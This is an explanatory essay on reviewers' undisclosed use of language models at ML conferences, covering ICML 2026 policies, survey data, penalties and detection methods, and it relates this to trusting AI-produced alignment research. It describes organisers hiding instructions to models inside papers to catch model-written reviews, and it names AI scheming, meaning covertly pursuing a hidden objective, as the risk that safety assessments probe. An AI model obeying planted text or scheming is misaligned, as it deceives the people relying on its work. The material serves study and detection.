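# Undisclosed language model use in peer review and what it means for automated alignment research

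## How peer review works, and what automated alignment research is

A language model (LLM) is an AI system that reads and writes text, such as Claude, GPT or Gemini. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of reviewers whom the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) had forbidden to use one. Of the 732 who answered, 165 (22.5%) said they had used one anyway.

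In peer review, researchers judge each other's papers before a conference or journal decides which ones to publish. Computer science conferences review full papers, much as journals do in other fields, and many researchers rate a paper at a leading conference at least as highly as one in a journal. The 165 reviewers were therefore helping to decide what counts as a published result in machine learning, and the researchers whose papers they judged had reason to think that a person had done the judging. AI systems now also carry out research on the safety of AI, and readers of that research have a similar difficulty, because much of the checking happened where they couldn't see it.

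### From submission to decision

ICML 2026 received 24,661 papers from 76,159 authors. Authors had until 28 January to upload papers of up to eight pages, plus references and appendices. They left their names off because review is double-blind, which means that neither authors nor reviewers learn who the others are. In early February the organisers matched each paper with reviewers, who had already "bid" on the submissions they felt able to judge. An area chair oversees the reviews of a group of papers and recommends decisions. The area chair checks that each paper has four qualified reviewers, makes sure that at least three good reviews come back, and has to find an emergency replacement if a reviewer stops responding.

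Reviewers get four weeks. Each one summarises the paper in their own words, describes its strengths and weaknesses, and grades its soundness, presentation, significance and originality from 1 to 4. ICML also asks for an overall recommendation from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), and a confidence score from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer knows the related work very well and has checked the mathematics carefully).

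Authors can start replying to the reviews on 24 March. The reviewers follow up, and the authors may answer once more. Each message is limited to 5,000 characters. Reviewers then discuss the paper with the area chair where the authors cannot see it. By 13 April the area chair writes a meta-review, which weighs the reviews and recommends acceptance or rejection. ICML tells area chairs to base it on the content of the reviews rather than on the average score. A senior area chair checks the recommendation, the four program chairs who run the conference make the final decision, and the authors hear on 30 April. ICML accepted about 27% of the 2026 submissions.

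### What readers take a review to be

The area chair receives about a page of text and a few scores from each reviewer. Nobody observes the reviewer reading the paper, so the area chair has to trust much about how the review was produced.

Part of that trust concerns expertise. ICML asks for reviewers with at least the research experience of a second-year graduate student and two published papers as a primary author, and it expects them to read the full body of every paper they review. When such a reviewer writes that a proof fails at its third step, people take the remark seriously because someone competent has presumably worked through the first two. Some of the reviewers in the survey who used no model gave this as their reason. One wanted the review to reflect "my own understanding and independent judgment".

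Readers also assume that the reviewers reached their views separately. Suppose, for illustration, that each reviewer misses a certain kind of flaw half the time. Three reviewers working independently will all miss it one time in eight. If all three instead rely on the same model's reading of the paper, and that model misses the flaw half the time, they will all miss it half the time. The area chair will see three reviews that agree, whether or not the model caught the flaw.

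Reviewers must also keep submitted papers confidential. A submission is usually unpublished, and reviewers may not show it to anyone without the program chairs' approval or use its ideas before it becomes public. A reviewer who pastes it into a commercial chatbot gives it to a company that may store it or train on it. In cases where ICML let reviewers give papers to a model, it therefore required a "privacy-compliant" service, meaning one that does not train on what users enter and limits how long it keeps the data. The program chairs admitted that they could not realistically enforce this requirement.

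A reviewer's use of a model may undermine one part of peer review, such as confidentiality or expert judgment, without affecting the others. A reviewer who has a model on their own computer write the entire review keeps the paper confidential, but the review isn't based on an expert's reading. Another reviewer might read the paper carefully and write every word of the review, but break confidentiality by checking for missed references with a service that doesn't keep the manuscript private.

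### Why authors have to review

Submissions to ICML nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2026, from 6,538 to 24,661. Submissions to CHI, the main conference on human-computer interaction, roughly doubled over the same years, from 3,182 to 6,730. The supply of good reviewers has grown much more slowly, according to Su and Su in *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for self-ranking in reviews*. Language models contribute to this growth in submissions as well as to the reviewing. In *What's New in ICML 2026 Peer Review*, Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues complain that some authors submit many small variations on one theme, and that generative AI makes the problem bigger.

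ICML recruits reviewers from among its authors. Its 2026 rules require authors to name one qualified author on each submission as a reciprocal reviewer, who will review other people's papers. One person can fill that role for at most two of their own papers, and anyone with four or more submissions must review in any case. Some papers are exempt, such as those with no qualified author. The program chairs justify the requirement by saying that authors should review for their peers because their peers review for them. If a reviewer submits no reviews or grossly inadequate ones, the conference can reject that reviewer's own papers without review.

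The main track had 90,822 reviews from about 17,300 reviewers, a little over five each, and ICML granted no reduced loads. Many of these reviewers had not volunteered, and they were reviewing while their own papers were under review at the same conference. Some of them probably looked for shortcuts. Survey respondents who admitted to inappropriate or doubtful use of a model commonly cited workload, time pressure, and confusion about which uses were allowed. These explanations are self-reported, and they don't establish that the same reviewers would have avoided using a model if they had had fewer papers to review.

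### How much of a review a model can supply

The phrase "used a language model" covers a wide range of conduct. A reviewer might read a paper and jot down that the main results have no error bars and that the strongest comparison method is three years old.

Polishing is the lightest kind of help. The reviewer writes these points out in full, and the model corrects the English without changing the content. Help with understanding comes earlier, when the reviewer is reading the paper and asks the model what a term means, how a step in a derivation works, or which older papers tried something similar. The reviewer still decides the verdict, but a wrong explanation from the model can affect it.

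The model does more when the reviewer asks it to expand notes, such as turning the jotted line into three paragraphs. Both criticisms are still the reviewer's, but the model may add that the missing error bars undermine the paper's central claim, a judgment the reviewer never made. With heavier use, the model supplies the criticisms too. The reviewer asks it for weaknesses, or for questions to put to the authors, and picks from its list. In the most extreme case, the reviewer uploads the paper, asks for a review and pastes in the result.

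ICML 2026 had two sets of rules. The no-LLM policy banned all of this. The limited-use policy let reviewers use a model to help them understand the paper and polish their reviews, but not to make judgements for them, so they could not ask it for strengths, weaknesses, an outline or a draft. Kim and colleagues had to count expanding notes as a use that the policy did not address. Reviewers could ask a model questions about the paper, but not for a summary. *Introducing ICML 2026 policy for LLMs in reviews* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2025) explains this restriction by the aim of keeping human assessment at the centre. Presumably, deciding what a paper's main point is was considered part of judging it.

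In practice, people slide from one level to the next. One respondent to the survey admitted that they had perhaps sometimes been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment", and a finished review may show no sign of this.

### Used, allowed, disclosed, detected

People discussing language model use in peer review tend to conflate four questions: whether the reviewer used a model, whether the rules allowed that use, whether the reviewer disclosed it by stating that a model had helped and with what, and whether anyone detected it. Answering one of these questions does little to settle the others.

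The best-known cases are those where the rules forbade using a language model and the organisers detected it. ICML sent out papers containing hidden text that instructed a model to include two particular phrases in its review. This test identified 795 reviews by 506 people who had used a model despite agreeing to the no-LLM policy, and the conference rejected 497 papers whose reciprocal reviewers were among those people. Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues (2026) add in *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* that they do not judge the quality of those reviews or the reviewers' intentions.

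Forbidden use can also go undetected. The organisers had excluded everyone they caught from the survey, so the 165 people in it were almost certainly reviewers whose use had not been detected.

The papers sent to reviewers under the limited-use policy contained the same hidden text, and the test flagged around 2.9% of their roughly 34,000 reviews, or about a thousand. Some of those reviewers may have only polished their prose in a chat that also contained the paper, while others may have had the model write the whole review, which their policy forbade. Since the test could not distinguish these cases, ICML did not penalize anyone based on a flag and told area chairs to take flagged reviews at face value.

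Tests for language model use can also produce false positives. A text classifier, which is software that estimates from a text alone whether a model wrote it, sometimes flags a person's own prose. The hidden-instruction test also flags reviewers who notice the planted text and quote it to complain about it. For that reason, a person looked at every review that ICML flagged.

Whether reviewers disclose their use of a model is separate from how they use it. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) let its 2026 reviewers use models but required them to disclose it. A reviewer who has a model tidy the grammar, which is allowed, still breaks the rules by not disclosing it. Disclosure also doesn't excuse a reviewer who gives a confidential manuscript to a service that will keep it, because doing so violates the code of ethics.

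ICML reviewers affirmed on the review form that they had followed their assigned policy on language model use, but they did not have to describe what a model had done for them. The conference also hid each reviewer's policy from the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair. A reviewer under the limited-use policy could therefore have a model rework every sentence of a review, within the rules, and nobody reading it would know.

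It is sometimes hard to establish what the rules were. ICML's instructions ban generative AI from area chairs' own work "in any form", but Kim and colleagues, several of whom helped run the conference, write that area chairs received no specific guidance on this. Some area chairs in the survey said they had avoided models because they were unsure whether they were allowed to use them.

### Alignment research, by people and by machines

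Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, and how to find out whether they do. The UK AI Security Institute describes the goal as powerful systems that behave reliably, without unintended or harmful behaviour. In automated alignment research, AI systems do much of this work, from coming up with ideas to running experiments and analysing the results. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) distinguishes empirical research (designing and running experiments), conceptual research (working out what to aim for and how to measure it) and direct work on a particular system, such as auditing its training data. Empirical research is the furthest along. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), for example, describes copies of Claude that proposed, ran and analysed their own experiments.

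*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes how such work might lead to a deployment decision. In its scenario, each generation of AI agents works with human researchers to study the next generation before its release. Together they produce a safety assessment, an overall judgement, based on many pieces of evidence, of how likely it is that the new system is safe to deploy. In the paper, this is the probability that the system is not scheming, where scheming means covertly pursuing a hidden objective. If the assessment is good enough, the developer deploys the new system, which then helps study its successor.

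Early on, people make most of the judgements. They choose the questions, decide what the experiments imply and put the assessment together, while AI agents write code, run tests and watch for bad behaviour. Even then, the agents make small decisions that affect later work, such as which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous result. Later, agents propose the research directions and draft the assessments, and people read those assessments much as a funding body reads reports on its grants.

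Someone judging a safety assessment produced by AI agents is in a similar position to an ICML area chair. Both read finished documents and need to know whether a competent reader vouched for each judgement and whether the pieces of evidence that agree were produced independently. Bowkis and colleagues worry particularly about independence, because agents that share the same training may share the same errors. Accepting a bad safety assessment has more serious consequences than accepting a bad paper, because a developer may put a misaligned system into use before anyone finds the mistake, whereas later researchers have a fair chance of finding the mistake in a paper.

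In both peer review and automated alignment research, it is hard to know how much to trust a check without knowing who or what made it. This problem can arise even when the use of models is no secret. A laboratory can know that agents did most of a project and still have no record of which steps a person checked, or whether a supposedly independent confirmation came from another copy of the same model.

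## What reviewers may do with language models, and what they must disclose

Conferences and journals set rules for which parts of a review a person must do, and a few also require reviewers to record what a model did. Kim and colleagues compared the rules that computer science conferences and some general science journals set for 2025 and 2026. Every venue wanted reviewers to form their own judgments, take responsibility for what they wrote, and keep manuscripts out of tools that might leak them. The other rules differ between venues and change from year to year. ICML banned models in 2025, then ran two policies side by side in 2026. NeurIPS, another very large machine learning conference, instead tightened its rules. In 2025 it let reviewers use a model to understand concepts, and in 2026 it limited them to a model it supplied, on selected papers.

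### From a ban to disclosure

ICML told its 2025 reviewers that using generative AI was "strictly prohibited". They could not write reviews with it or enter "any content from any submission or review" into it, and the same rule applied to area chairs writing meta-reviews. The computer vision conferences CVPR and ECCV had full bans in 2026, as did ISCA, a computer architecture conference. ISCA's organisers base their ban on confidentiality. They point out in *Guidelines for Use of Generative AI Tools* that even a draft review discloses what is in the paper. They also expect reviewers to destroy their copies of submissions afterwards, which is hard to ensure once a copy has gone to a chatbot. Many publishers outside computer science also have bans, according to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026).

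A milder rule lets reviewers use a model on their own prose but not on the paper. The University of Warwick's *Reviewer Guidelines* for AAMAS 2027, a conference on AI agents, allow proofreading and help with clarity, as long as reviewers put no text, figures, results or code from the submission into the tool. The Academy of Management, which publishes management journals, has the same rule. Nature and PNAS also allow help only with language, though Nature lets reviewers share a manuscript with a tool that isn't "unsecured or public". AAAI, which organizes one of the longest-running AI conferences, lets its reviewers use tools to improve a review's wording "but not to generate its content".

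Some venues also let reviewers use tools to help assess the science. ACL Rolling Review, the shared reviewing system for computational linguistics conferences, allows tools that help check proofs. This is a significant step because the reviewer has to give the tool part of the submission.

The program chairs based ICLR's 2026 rule on two duties from the conference's code of ethics, rather than on a list of permitted tasks. Reviewers had to disclose any use of a model because the code requires people to acknowledge all contributions to the work. The code also forbids false or misleading claims, so a reviewer was responsible for a model's mistakes as if they were their own. ICLR applied both duties to area chairs as well.

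For 2027, ICLR's *Policy on LLM use for writing reviews or meta reviews* requires much more. Anyone who uses a model to generate or edit any part of a review must also submit the assessment they wrote themselves beforehand and every prompt from the conversation. The authors never see this material, but senior area chairs and program chairs may compare it with the final review. The organisers suggest that reviewers skip the model and submit the original, since they are "much more interested in your unedited thoughts".

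Few other venues require disclosure. COLM, a conference on language models, wanted its 2026 reviewers to disclose any use, "whether cosmetic or not". The review form for the 2027 meeting of QIP, a conference on quantum information, has a field for the nature and extent of the use, according to QIP's *Policy for AI in Reviewing*. Elsewhere, reviewers mostly promise to follow the rules. On the NeurIPS (2026) form, they acknowledge that they have followed the code of conduct, including the policies on language models. At AISTATS, a conference on AI and statistics, they confirm that they wrote the review themselves. These promises have some value, but a reader can't learn from them how a particular review was written. AAAI's reviewer policy asks for no statement about polishing, and the ACM conferences, including CHI, don't require one either.

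The NeurIPS rule on reviewers' use of language models is short, but it can leave people unsure what it allows. Under the conference's handbook, reviewers "must not use LLMs except for papers where this is specifically allowed". The Transmitter, citing the handbook, reported that reviewers could still use chatbots for background research.

### Two policies at one conference

ICML's program chairs had concluded that any single rule would alienate a large part of the community. In November 2025 they surveyed past reviewers. They asked 500 people about the eventual pair of policies, and 74 replied. As reviewers, around 40% of the 74 strongly preferred the no-LLM policy and around 30% strongly preferred the limited-use policy. As authors, about half would have insisted that their papers be reviewed without models. Agarwal and colleagues also found that about 40% of respondents would be hampered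 by a ban on writing help and might refuse to review.

The conference therefore asked authors whether they required the no-LLM policy or would accept either policy, and asked reviewers which they preferred. Anyone who was an author on a paper with the no-LLM requirement had to be willing to review under that policy too. The conference then assigned each reviewer one policy for all the papers they reviewed. Papers with the no-LLM requirement went only to reviewers working under that policy, while other papers could have reviewers from both groups.

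When ICML asked authors and reviewers to choose a policy, support for a ban was lower than the earlier survey had suggested. Authors required the no-LLM policy for 29.4% of main-track papers. Among reviewers, 16.2% preferred it, 33.9% preferred limited use, and 49.9% were content with either. The earlier survey drew few replies, so people with strong feelings may have been overrepresented in it. To have enough reviewers for the papers that required the no-LLM policy, ICML placed 63% of all reviewers under it, most of whom had agreed to the policy without preferring it.

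Under the limited-use policy, reviewers could not ask a model to judge a paper's quality or significance, suggest key points for the review, or propose questions for the authors. In ICML's example of permitted use, the reviewer asks a model about mathematical concepts and related work while reading the paper. The reviewer then writes, without the model, a summary, the strengths and weaknesses, an overall judgment with three main reasons, and their questions. After that, they have the model polish the text and check the result for embellishments themselves. The order matters because a reviewer who has already written down a judgment will notice if the polished version contains a different one.

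### Penalties

ICML 2026 deleted every review that it detected breaking its no-LLM policy. If these made up more than half of a person's reviews, as they did for 51 of the 506 people caught, it also deleted the rest and removed the person from the reviewer pool. The harshest penalty was the rejection of reviewers' own papers. Agarwal and colleagues report that 398 of the 506 were reciprocal reviewers, and the 497 rejected papers were theirs. The other 108 had broken the same policy but lost no paper under this rule, because they were not serving as reciprocal reviewers for any active submission. Coauthors lost their paper too, whether or not they knew about the violation, and some of these papers already had a full set of reviews.

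ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* would have allowed the conference to go further. ICML can reject every submission that lists an offending reviewer as an author, whether or not that person is a reciprocal reviewer. It also collects the names of people who violate its ethics standards and may give them to other conferences and journals on request.

ICLR mostly punishes faults in the review. In 2026, reviewers could have their own papers rejected if their reviews contained false claims or invented references, or if they broke confidentiality by giving a manuscript to a model. Authors who received such a review could send the evidence privately to the area chairs, and ICLR used detection software only to decide which reviews the area chairs should look at. The 2027 rules add an offence that concerns disclosure. Reviewers are treated as misrepresenting their work if a model writes their "original"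 assessment or if their final review differs substantially from that assessment. They may have all their papers rejected or face restrictions on future submissions.

AISTATS has a gentler remedy for 2027. If its area chairs suspect that a model wrote a review, they treat the review as missing and find another reviewer. This spares the first reviewer's coauthors, but it adds to the venue's reviewing load and does little to deter the first reviewer. Because suspicion is enough, a person who writes like a chatbot could also have honest work set aside.

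### Four hard cases

A policy that lists permitted tasks can miss some that reviewers use models for. Kim and colleagues surveyed reviewers and found four uses that ICML's limited-use policy did not explicitly cover. Among the 425 respondents who reviewed under that policy, 40.7% had used a model to check technical correctness, 22.8% to expand notes into full text, 15.3% to understand, evaluate or answer the authors' replies, and 4.5% to combine several reviewers' views during the discussion. A few had also used a model to look for hidden instructions in a submission or to criticize their own draft before submitting it.

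Suppose a reviewer doubts a step in a proof and pastes the proof into a model. ICML's 2025 ban and the AAMAS rule both forbid this, since the proof is part of the submission, but ACL Rolling Review allows it. The limited-use policy lets reviewers ask clarifying questions but forbids them to delegate critique. Asking why line four follows sounds like a clarifying question and asking whether it is wrong sounds like critique, but a good model will point out the same gap in reply to either. ICLR's 2027 reviewers must disclose the check, but may be unsure whether they must also hand over the conversation. That duty applies to people who used a model to generate or edit text, and this reviewer might have written every word alone.

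Using a model to expand bullet points is hard to classify, because a model that turns six terse notes into a page of prose adds reasons that weren't in the notes. AAAI's wording seems to forbid this, and so, probably, does AAMAS's requirement that the reviewer remain "the sole author". ICLR's 2027 rule handles this case best, because the reviewer enters the notes as the original assessment and a chair can see what the model added.

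A reviewer who thinks most clearly in Korean might write a complete, careful review in Korean and have a model translate it, so that all the English is the model's but every judgment is still the reviewer's. This isn't rare, since about a third of the ICML survey's respondents had spent less than three years at an institution that worked in English. The limited-use policy doesn't mention translation, but it allows polishing, so it's hard to see why translation would be forbidden. The no-LLM policy exempted only "inadvertent use" in tools such as search engines and spelling checkers, which doesn't cover deliberately translating a whole review with a model. An ICLR reviewer would submit the Korean text alongside the English. AAMAS reviewers would have a further difficulty, because a review that discusses a paper's unpublished results in any detail contains some of the submission.

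Reviewers might also use a model to summarise the authors' reply, which at NeurIPS can run to 10,000 characters for each review. ICML forbade asking a model to summarise a paper because it wanted people to do the assessing, and the same reasoning should apply to a reply. The authors are arguing that the reviewer made a mistake, and a model that summarises their argument selects which parts of it to keep. But the policy mentions only summaries of the paper. The survey also combined understanding, evaluating and responding to a reply in a single answer, so the 15.3% may include both people who asked what one sentence meant and people who let a model judge whether the authors' argument succeeded.

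### The case for each approach

People who favour a ban usually start from the promise of confidentiality made to authors. NeurIPS tells its reviewers that authors submit in trust that their work will not leak beyond the people responsible for reviewing it. Running a model on the reviewer's own computer would address that concern, but many supporters of a ban also object on principle. In the ICML survey, 11.8% of the reviewers who had not used a model and gave a reason objected to machine reviewing regardless of what the models could do. One wrote, "Peer review is the responsibility of peers, and not machines". Others feared that any permitted use would grow until models wrote entire reviews.

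Critics answer that a ban binds only reviewers who would have behaved well anyway. Respondents complained that unenforceable restrictions "punish honest reviewers while doing nothing about bad actors", and some senior researchers had told ICML's organisers that earlier bans were unrealistic. Supporters fairly reply that people sometimes break most rules of research conduct, and few would drop the rule against plagiarism because some plagiarists escape, though this defence weakens as violations become more common. Attempts to enforce a ban have also drawn objections. After NeurIPS hid instructions to models in the papers it sent out in 2026, Sören Auer, a computer scientist who was reviewing for it, objected to "treating your reviewers as suspects". Nihar Shah, ICML's scientific integrity chair, replied that ICML's similar test had met with "overwhelming support" from researchers tired of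 pasted reviews.

Limited use is attractive because many careful people already work this way. Liu, in *Both sides of LLM peer review at ICML 2026*, describes a model's help with "the boring parts of being a careful reviewer". When a paper reports beating five older methods, someone has to check the appendix and the earlier papers to see whether the comparison was fair, and a tired reviewer tends to skip this. The argument is strong, but it is awkward for the policy Liu was reviewing under, because judging whether a comparison was fair is very close to checking technical correctness, which the policy had not addressed, and not far from finding a weakness, which it forbade reviewers to use a model for.

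Critics of limited use usually object that nobody else can check whether a reviewer stayed within the limits. ICML's program chairs accepted this, but replied that conferences have always trusted reviewers to keep papers confidential without being able to watch them, and that people are more likely to follow a policy they chose. The second argument is more convincing for the no-LLM policy than for limited use, where a reviewer can exceed the limits without noticing.

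ICLR's 2026 approach avoids drawing that line. It matters little to authors whether a person or a model invented a false criticism, and the venue can check the criticism against the paper without knowing how the reviewer worked. Many respondents to the ICML survey similarly wanted conferences to hold reviewers accountable for the reviews they submit. But a review can be free of errors without being anyone's opinion. A model can produce three accurate, generic criticisms of almost any paper, and a rule that only makes reviewers responsible for content gives a chair no grounds to object to them. Disclosure is supposed to fill this gap. The essay *AI's latest casualty* argues that because authors have to disclose a model's help, it is only fair that reviewers do too.

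A reviewer who let a model do the judging has little reason to admit it. ICLR's 2027 rule makes lying more work, because the reviewer now has to produce a plausible original. Kim and colleagues would rather make honesty easier. They propose a form on which reviewers could report a wide range of uses without stigma, such as repeatedly questioning a model about whether a theorem was correct. The two ideas conflict to some extent, because a venue that threatens to reject reviewers' papers over a mismatch will find it hard to persuade them that disclosure is safe.

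If the venue supplied the model, it could record how reviewers used it without relying on them to disclose it. NeurIPS is testing this in 2026 with reviewers and authors who consented to take part. For each paper, the organisers randomly assign the reviewer to work without a model, to have open-ended access to one inside the reviewing system, or to use the model with more structured guidance. They log everything reviewers type and everything the model returns, replacing names with random strings. Area chairs rate the reviews without knowing which condition produced them.

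Several respondents to the ICML survey had asked for a tool like this. It would keep manuscripts in one place and give the same help to all reviewers, who now use whatever they have. Of the 333 tools that respondents listed with a type of access, only 16.2% came through an employer or university, and Kim and colleagues could not tell from such answers whether a given use met the privacy rules. They concede that a reviewer who wants no record can still open another chatbot, and suggest that venues value such tools for the support they give reviewers as well as for compliance. A shared model also gives authors a single model to write for. NeurIPS warns reviewers that some authors may have adjusted their wording so that a model will judge it favourably, without hiding any instructions in the paper.

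### What ICML's reviewers want next

The July 2026 survey also asked what future rules should allow. Its 1,486 respondents were a small and rather conscientious share of those who had served. Among the reviewers who responded, 41% held the Gold award, which ICML gave to a quarter of all reviewers.

If reviewers could be relied on to follow the rules, at least 93% of each part of this group (area chairs, reviewers who had used a model, and reviewers who had not) would allow models to help with at least one activity. The three uses that the limited-use policy already permitted had the most support: polishing, understanding the paper and looking up related work. Support was much lower for drafting parts of a review, finding strengths and weaknesses, and assessing originality or significance. Area chairs were warier than reviewers of using models to understand papers or check correctness, but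 more in favor of using them to combine several reviews, which is the area chairs' job.

The next survey question was whether people would change their preferred policy if reviewers did not fully comply. Of the 723 who answered in their own words, 43.6% said they would not, 4% said they would, and the rest described a policy without saying whether they would change it. The few who would change split between banning everything and permitting nearly everything. Another question, which 826 people answered, was how to help reviewers write good reviews that are still their own. Some argued that individual responsibility was not enough and asked conferences for fewer papers per reviewer, better matching of papers to expertise, rewards for good reviews, and clearer guidance with worked examples of what is allowed.

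Respondents were more divided over openly AI-written reviews. AAAI gave every paper under full review one clearly labelled AI review in 2026 and is continuing the pilot for 2027. According to AAAI's call for papers, these reviews contain no ratings or recommendations, reviewers see them only after submitting their own, and people make all the decisions. When asked whether ICML should try something similar, 53.9% of 1,457 respondents supported some form of pilot, 29.9% opposed it and 16.1% were unsure. Most of that support was for a service that authors could opt into, which 31.7% of respondents favoured. Only 22.2% wanted AI reviews for every submission, which is fewer than opposed any pilot.

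## How language model use in reviews is detected

A venue that bans language models, or allows them only for polishing, needs a way to tell when reviewers break the rule. Careful reading is not enough, since people did barely better than chance at telling model text from human text in several studies cited in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024).

Liang and colleagues use statistics to estimate how much model-written text a whole conference's reviews contain, while text classifiers are used to classify one review at a time. In ICML's hidden-instruction test, the organisers hide an instruction to language models in the paper, then check the review for signs that a model followed it.

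### The share of model text in a whole conference

Language models overuse some words. Sentences in ICLR 2024 reviews were 9.8 times as likely to contain "commendable" as sentences in earlier reviews, and 34.7 times as likely to contain "meticulous". People use these words too, so finding one in a review doesn't prove that a model wrote it. But word frequencies across tens of thousands of reviews can show how much of the text came from a model.

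Liang and colleagues treat all the reviews together as a mixture:

α × model text + (1 − α) × human text

Here α is the share of model text, and the researchers look for the α that best fits the reviews. They first collected text of known origin. Their human examples were reviews from the 2018 to 2022 ICLR conferences, written before ChatGPT came out in November 2022. For the model examples, they gave a language model papers and the reviewer instructions and had it write reviews.

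Next they counted adjectives, leaving out technical terms, and worked out the share of human sentences and the share of model sentences that contain each one. From these shares they calculated P(x), the probability that a person would write a sentence with exactly the adjectives in sentence x, and Q(x), the same probability for a model. The calculation multiplies the shares together as if adjectives occurred independently, which isn't quite true but keeps the problem manageable.

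Finally, they looked for the α that makes the whole body of reviews most probable, which is the α that maximises the sum of log[(1 − α)P(x) + αQ(x)] over all sentences x.

As an invented example, suppose "commendable" appears in 1 of every 1,000 human sentences, 20 of every 1,000 model sentences, and 3 of every 1,000 sentences in a new conference's reviews. If α is the share of review sentences written by a model, the best fit solves 20α + (1 − α) = 3, so α is 2/19, or about 10.5%. But people would have written about three in ten of the sentences containing the word, so an organiser who accused everyone who used it would often be wrong. Using many adjectives makes the estimate for the whole conference much more precise, but it doesn't identify which reviewers used a model.

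To test the method, the researchers mixed human and model reviews in known proportions, with up to 25% model text. Their estimates were within 1.8 percentage points of the true proportion for ICLR 2023 and NeurIPS 2022, and within 2.4 points for CoRL 2022, a robotics conference. When they instead counted the labels from the best classifier they tried, the error reached 6.2 points on the ICLR reviews. An error of two points is small compared with the change they found at ICLR, where the estimate rose from 1.6% just before ChatGPT's release to 10.6% a year later.

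The estimate α barely rose when Liang and colleagues had ChatGPT correct the typos and grammar in human reviews. When they condensed reviews into outlines and had a model expand them, the method counted nearly all of the result as model text. A high α can therefore include many reviews in which every criticism came from a person. Liang and colleagues don't believe that many reviewers were using ChatGPT to write entire reviews.

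The reference texts also go out of date, since models and people both change their vocabulary. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) later applied the method in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* using reference text from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, and they warn that this may undercount reviewers who used Claude or Gemini. They also estimated α for single reviews and treated a review as model-assisted if its estimate was above 15%. That is reasonable for comparing large groups of reviews, as they did. But a single review may have only about twenty sentences, so its estimate must be much less reliable than the estimate for a conference and would be poor evidence against a particular reviewer.

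### Classifying one review at a time

Pangram, a commercial classifier, is a neural network trained on pairs of texts, one written by a person and the other a close match written by a model. Because both texts cover the same topic, the network has to learn differences in how people and models write. GPTZero, another commercial product, is also trained on large collections of human and model writing, though its makers haven't published the details. Both products sort texts into "AI", "Mixed" and "Human".

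Many free classifiers work without this training. They run the text through a language model and measure how predictable each word is from the words before it. The simplest, LogLikelihood, averages these measurements. A high average suggests that a model wrote the text, since models tend to produce likely words. Fast-DetectGPT compares the words with alternatives that a model might have produced in their place, and Binoculars compares the predictions of two models.

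These free tools give each review a score, and someone has to choose the score above which a review counts as model-written. A lower threshold catches more model text but also wrongly flags more human-written reviews. Reviews written before ChatGPT's release help set the threshold, because any that are flagged are false positives.

Researchers can also use old reviews to check a finished classifier. *Pangram Predicts 21% of ICLR Reviews are AI-Generated* (Emi, 2025) describes such a check by the company that sells Pangram. The company's newer model sorts texts into five categories, from fully human-written through three degrees of AI editing to fully AI-generated. It wrongly labelled about 1 in 1,000 ICLR reviews from 2022 as lightly AI-edited, 1 in 5,000 as moderately edited, 1 in 10,000 as heavily edited and none as fully AI-generated.

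That is an impressive record on reviews that people wrote without help. But hardly anyone was polishing reviews with a chatbot back then, so the check can't show how the classifier handles human reviews that a model has polished, which is the most important case under a limited-use policy.

### Reviews that are partly human

In *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable*, Saha, Juneja and colleagues (2026) took 3,499 reviews of 1,086 papers, all from 2017 or earlier, and had models write new reviews of the same papers with varying amounts of human input.

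For the fully generated reviews, the model received the paper and the conference's guidelines, sometimes with general advice on reviewing. For another group of reviews, it received the paper and the key points of a real review, which it expanded to about four times their length. For the polished reviews, it received only the human review, with instructions to improve the grammar, flow and clarity without changing the content. Saha and colleagues discarded any polished review more than 1.25 times as long as the original.

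They also ran 2,000 reviews through software meant to disguise model text, which brought the collection to 50,156 reviews, and then tried five classifiers on it. The table shows the percentage of each kind of review that the classifiers labelled AI-generated in the harder part of the collection, which came from five models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a variety of prompts. For Pangram and GPTZero, it counts only the label "AI", not "Mixed".

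| Classifier | Generated, basic prompt | Generated, detailed prompt | Expanded from key points | Polished human review | Unaided human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97.0 | 99.3 | 92.6 | 3.1 | 0.0 |
| GPTZero | 96.0 | 95.8 | 89.4 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 72.1 | 68.2 | 63.1 | 4.6 | 0.2 |
| LogLikelihood | 46.0 | 40.9 | 30.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Binoculars | 21.6 | 22.3 | 14.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 |

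Pangram caught 98.3% of the fully generated reviews across both kinds, and it flagged none of the reviews that people wrote unaided. A venue could almost rely on it if every review were either fully generated or written without a model. The free classifiers were much weaker. Fast-DetectGPT had been nearly perfect on fully generated reviews from GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, but it caught only about 70% of those from the more varied set of models and prompts.

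Pangram labelled 3.1% of the polished reviews "AI", although all of them complied with a polishing-only rule. Saha and colleagues checked by hand that the models hadn't added technical content to the flagged reviews. The rate varied widely with the model that did the polishing, from 0.5% for GPT-5 to 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 5.5% for Qwen 3, an open-weight model. Two equally honest reviewers could therefore face very different risks of being flagged because they used different chatbots.

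Translation was more likely than a writing assistant's edits to make Pangram label a review "AI". Saha and colleagues accepted every suggestion that the writing assistant Grammarly made for 100 human reviews, and Pangram labelled 89 of the edited reviews "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". They found no public collection of reviews in other languages, so they tested translation by putting English reviews into German, Chinese and Japanese and back, with a different service for each direction. Pangram labelled 1.1% or 4.5% of the reviews translated through Chinese as "AI", depending on which service handled which direction. A reviewer who drafts in Korean and uses machine translation could face a similar risk.

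NeurIPS 2025 had more than 75,000 reviews. Saha and colleagues point out that a false-positive rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrong accusations. Even a rate of 0.1% would mean 75. The 2,250 figure is a worst case because it assumes that every review was polished with a language model. If a third of the reviewers had polished their reviews and the rest had used no model, Pangram would wrongly flag about 750.

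The share of flags that are wrong also depends on how reviewers use models. Suppose that models fully generated 10% of 75,000 reviews and polished another 40%, and that people wrote the rest unaided. At the tested rates, Pangram would flag about 7,370 of the generated reviews and 930 of the polished ones. If the rules allowed models only for polishing, about one in nine of these flags would be against a reviewer who had followed them.

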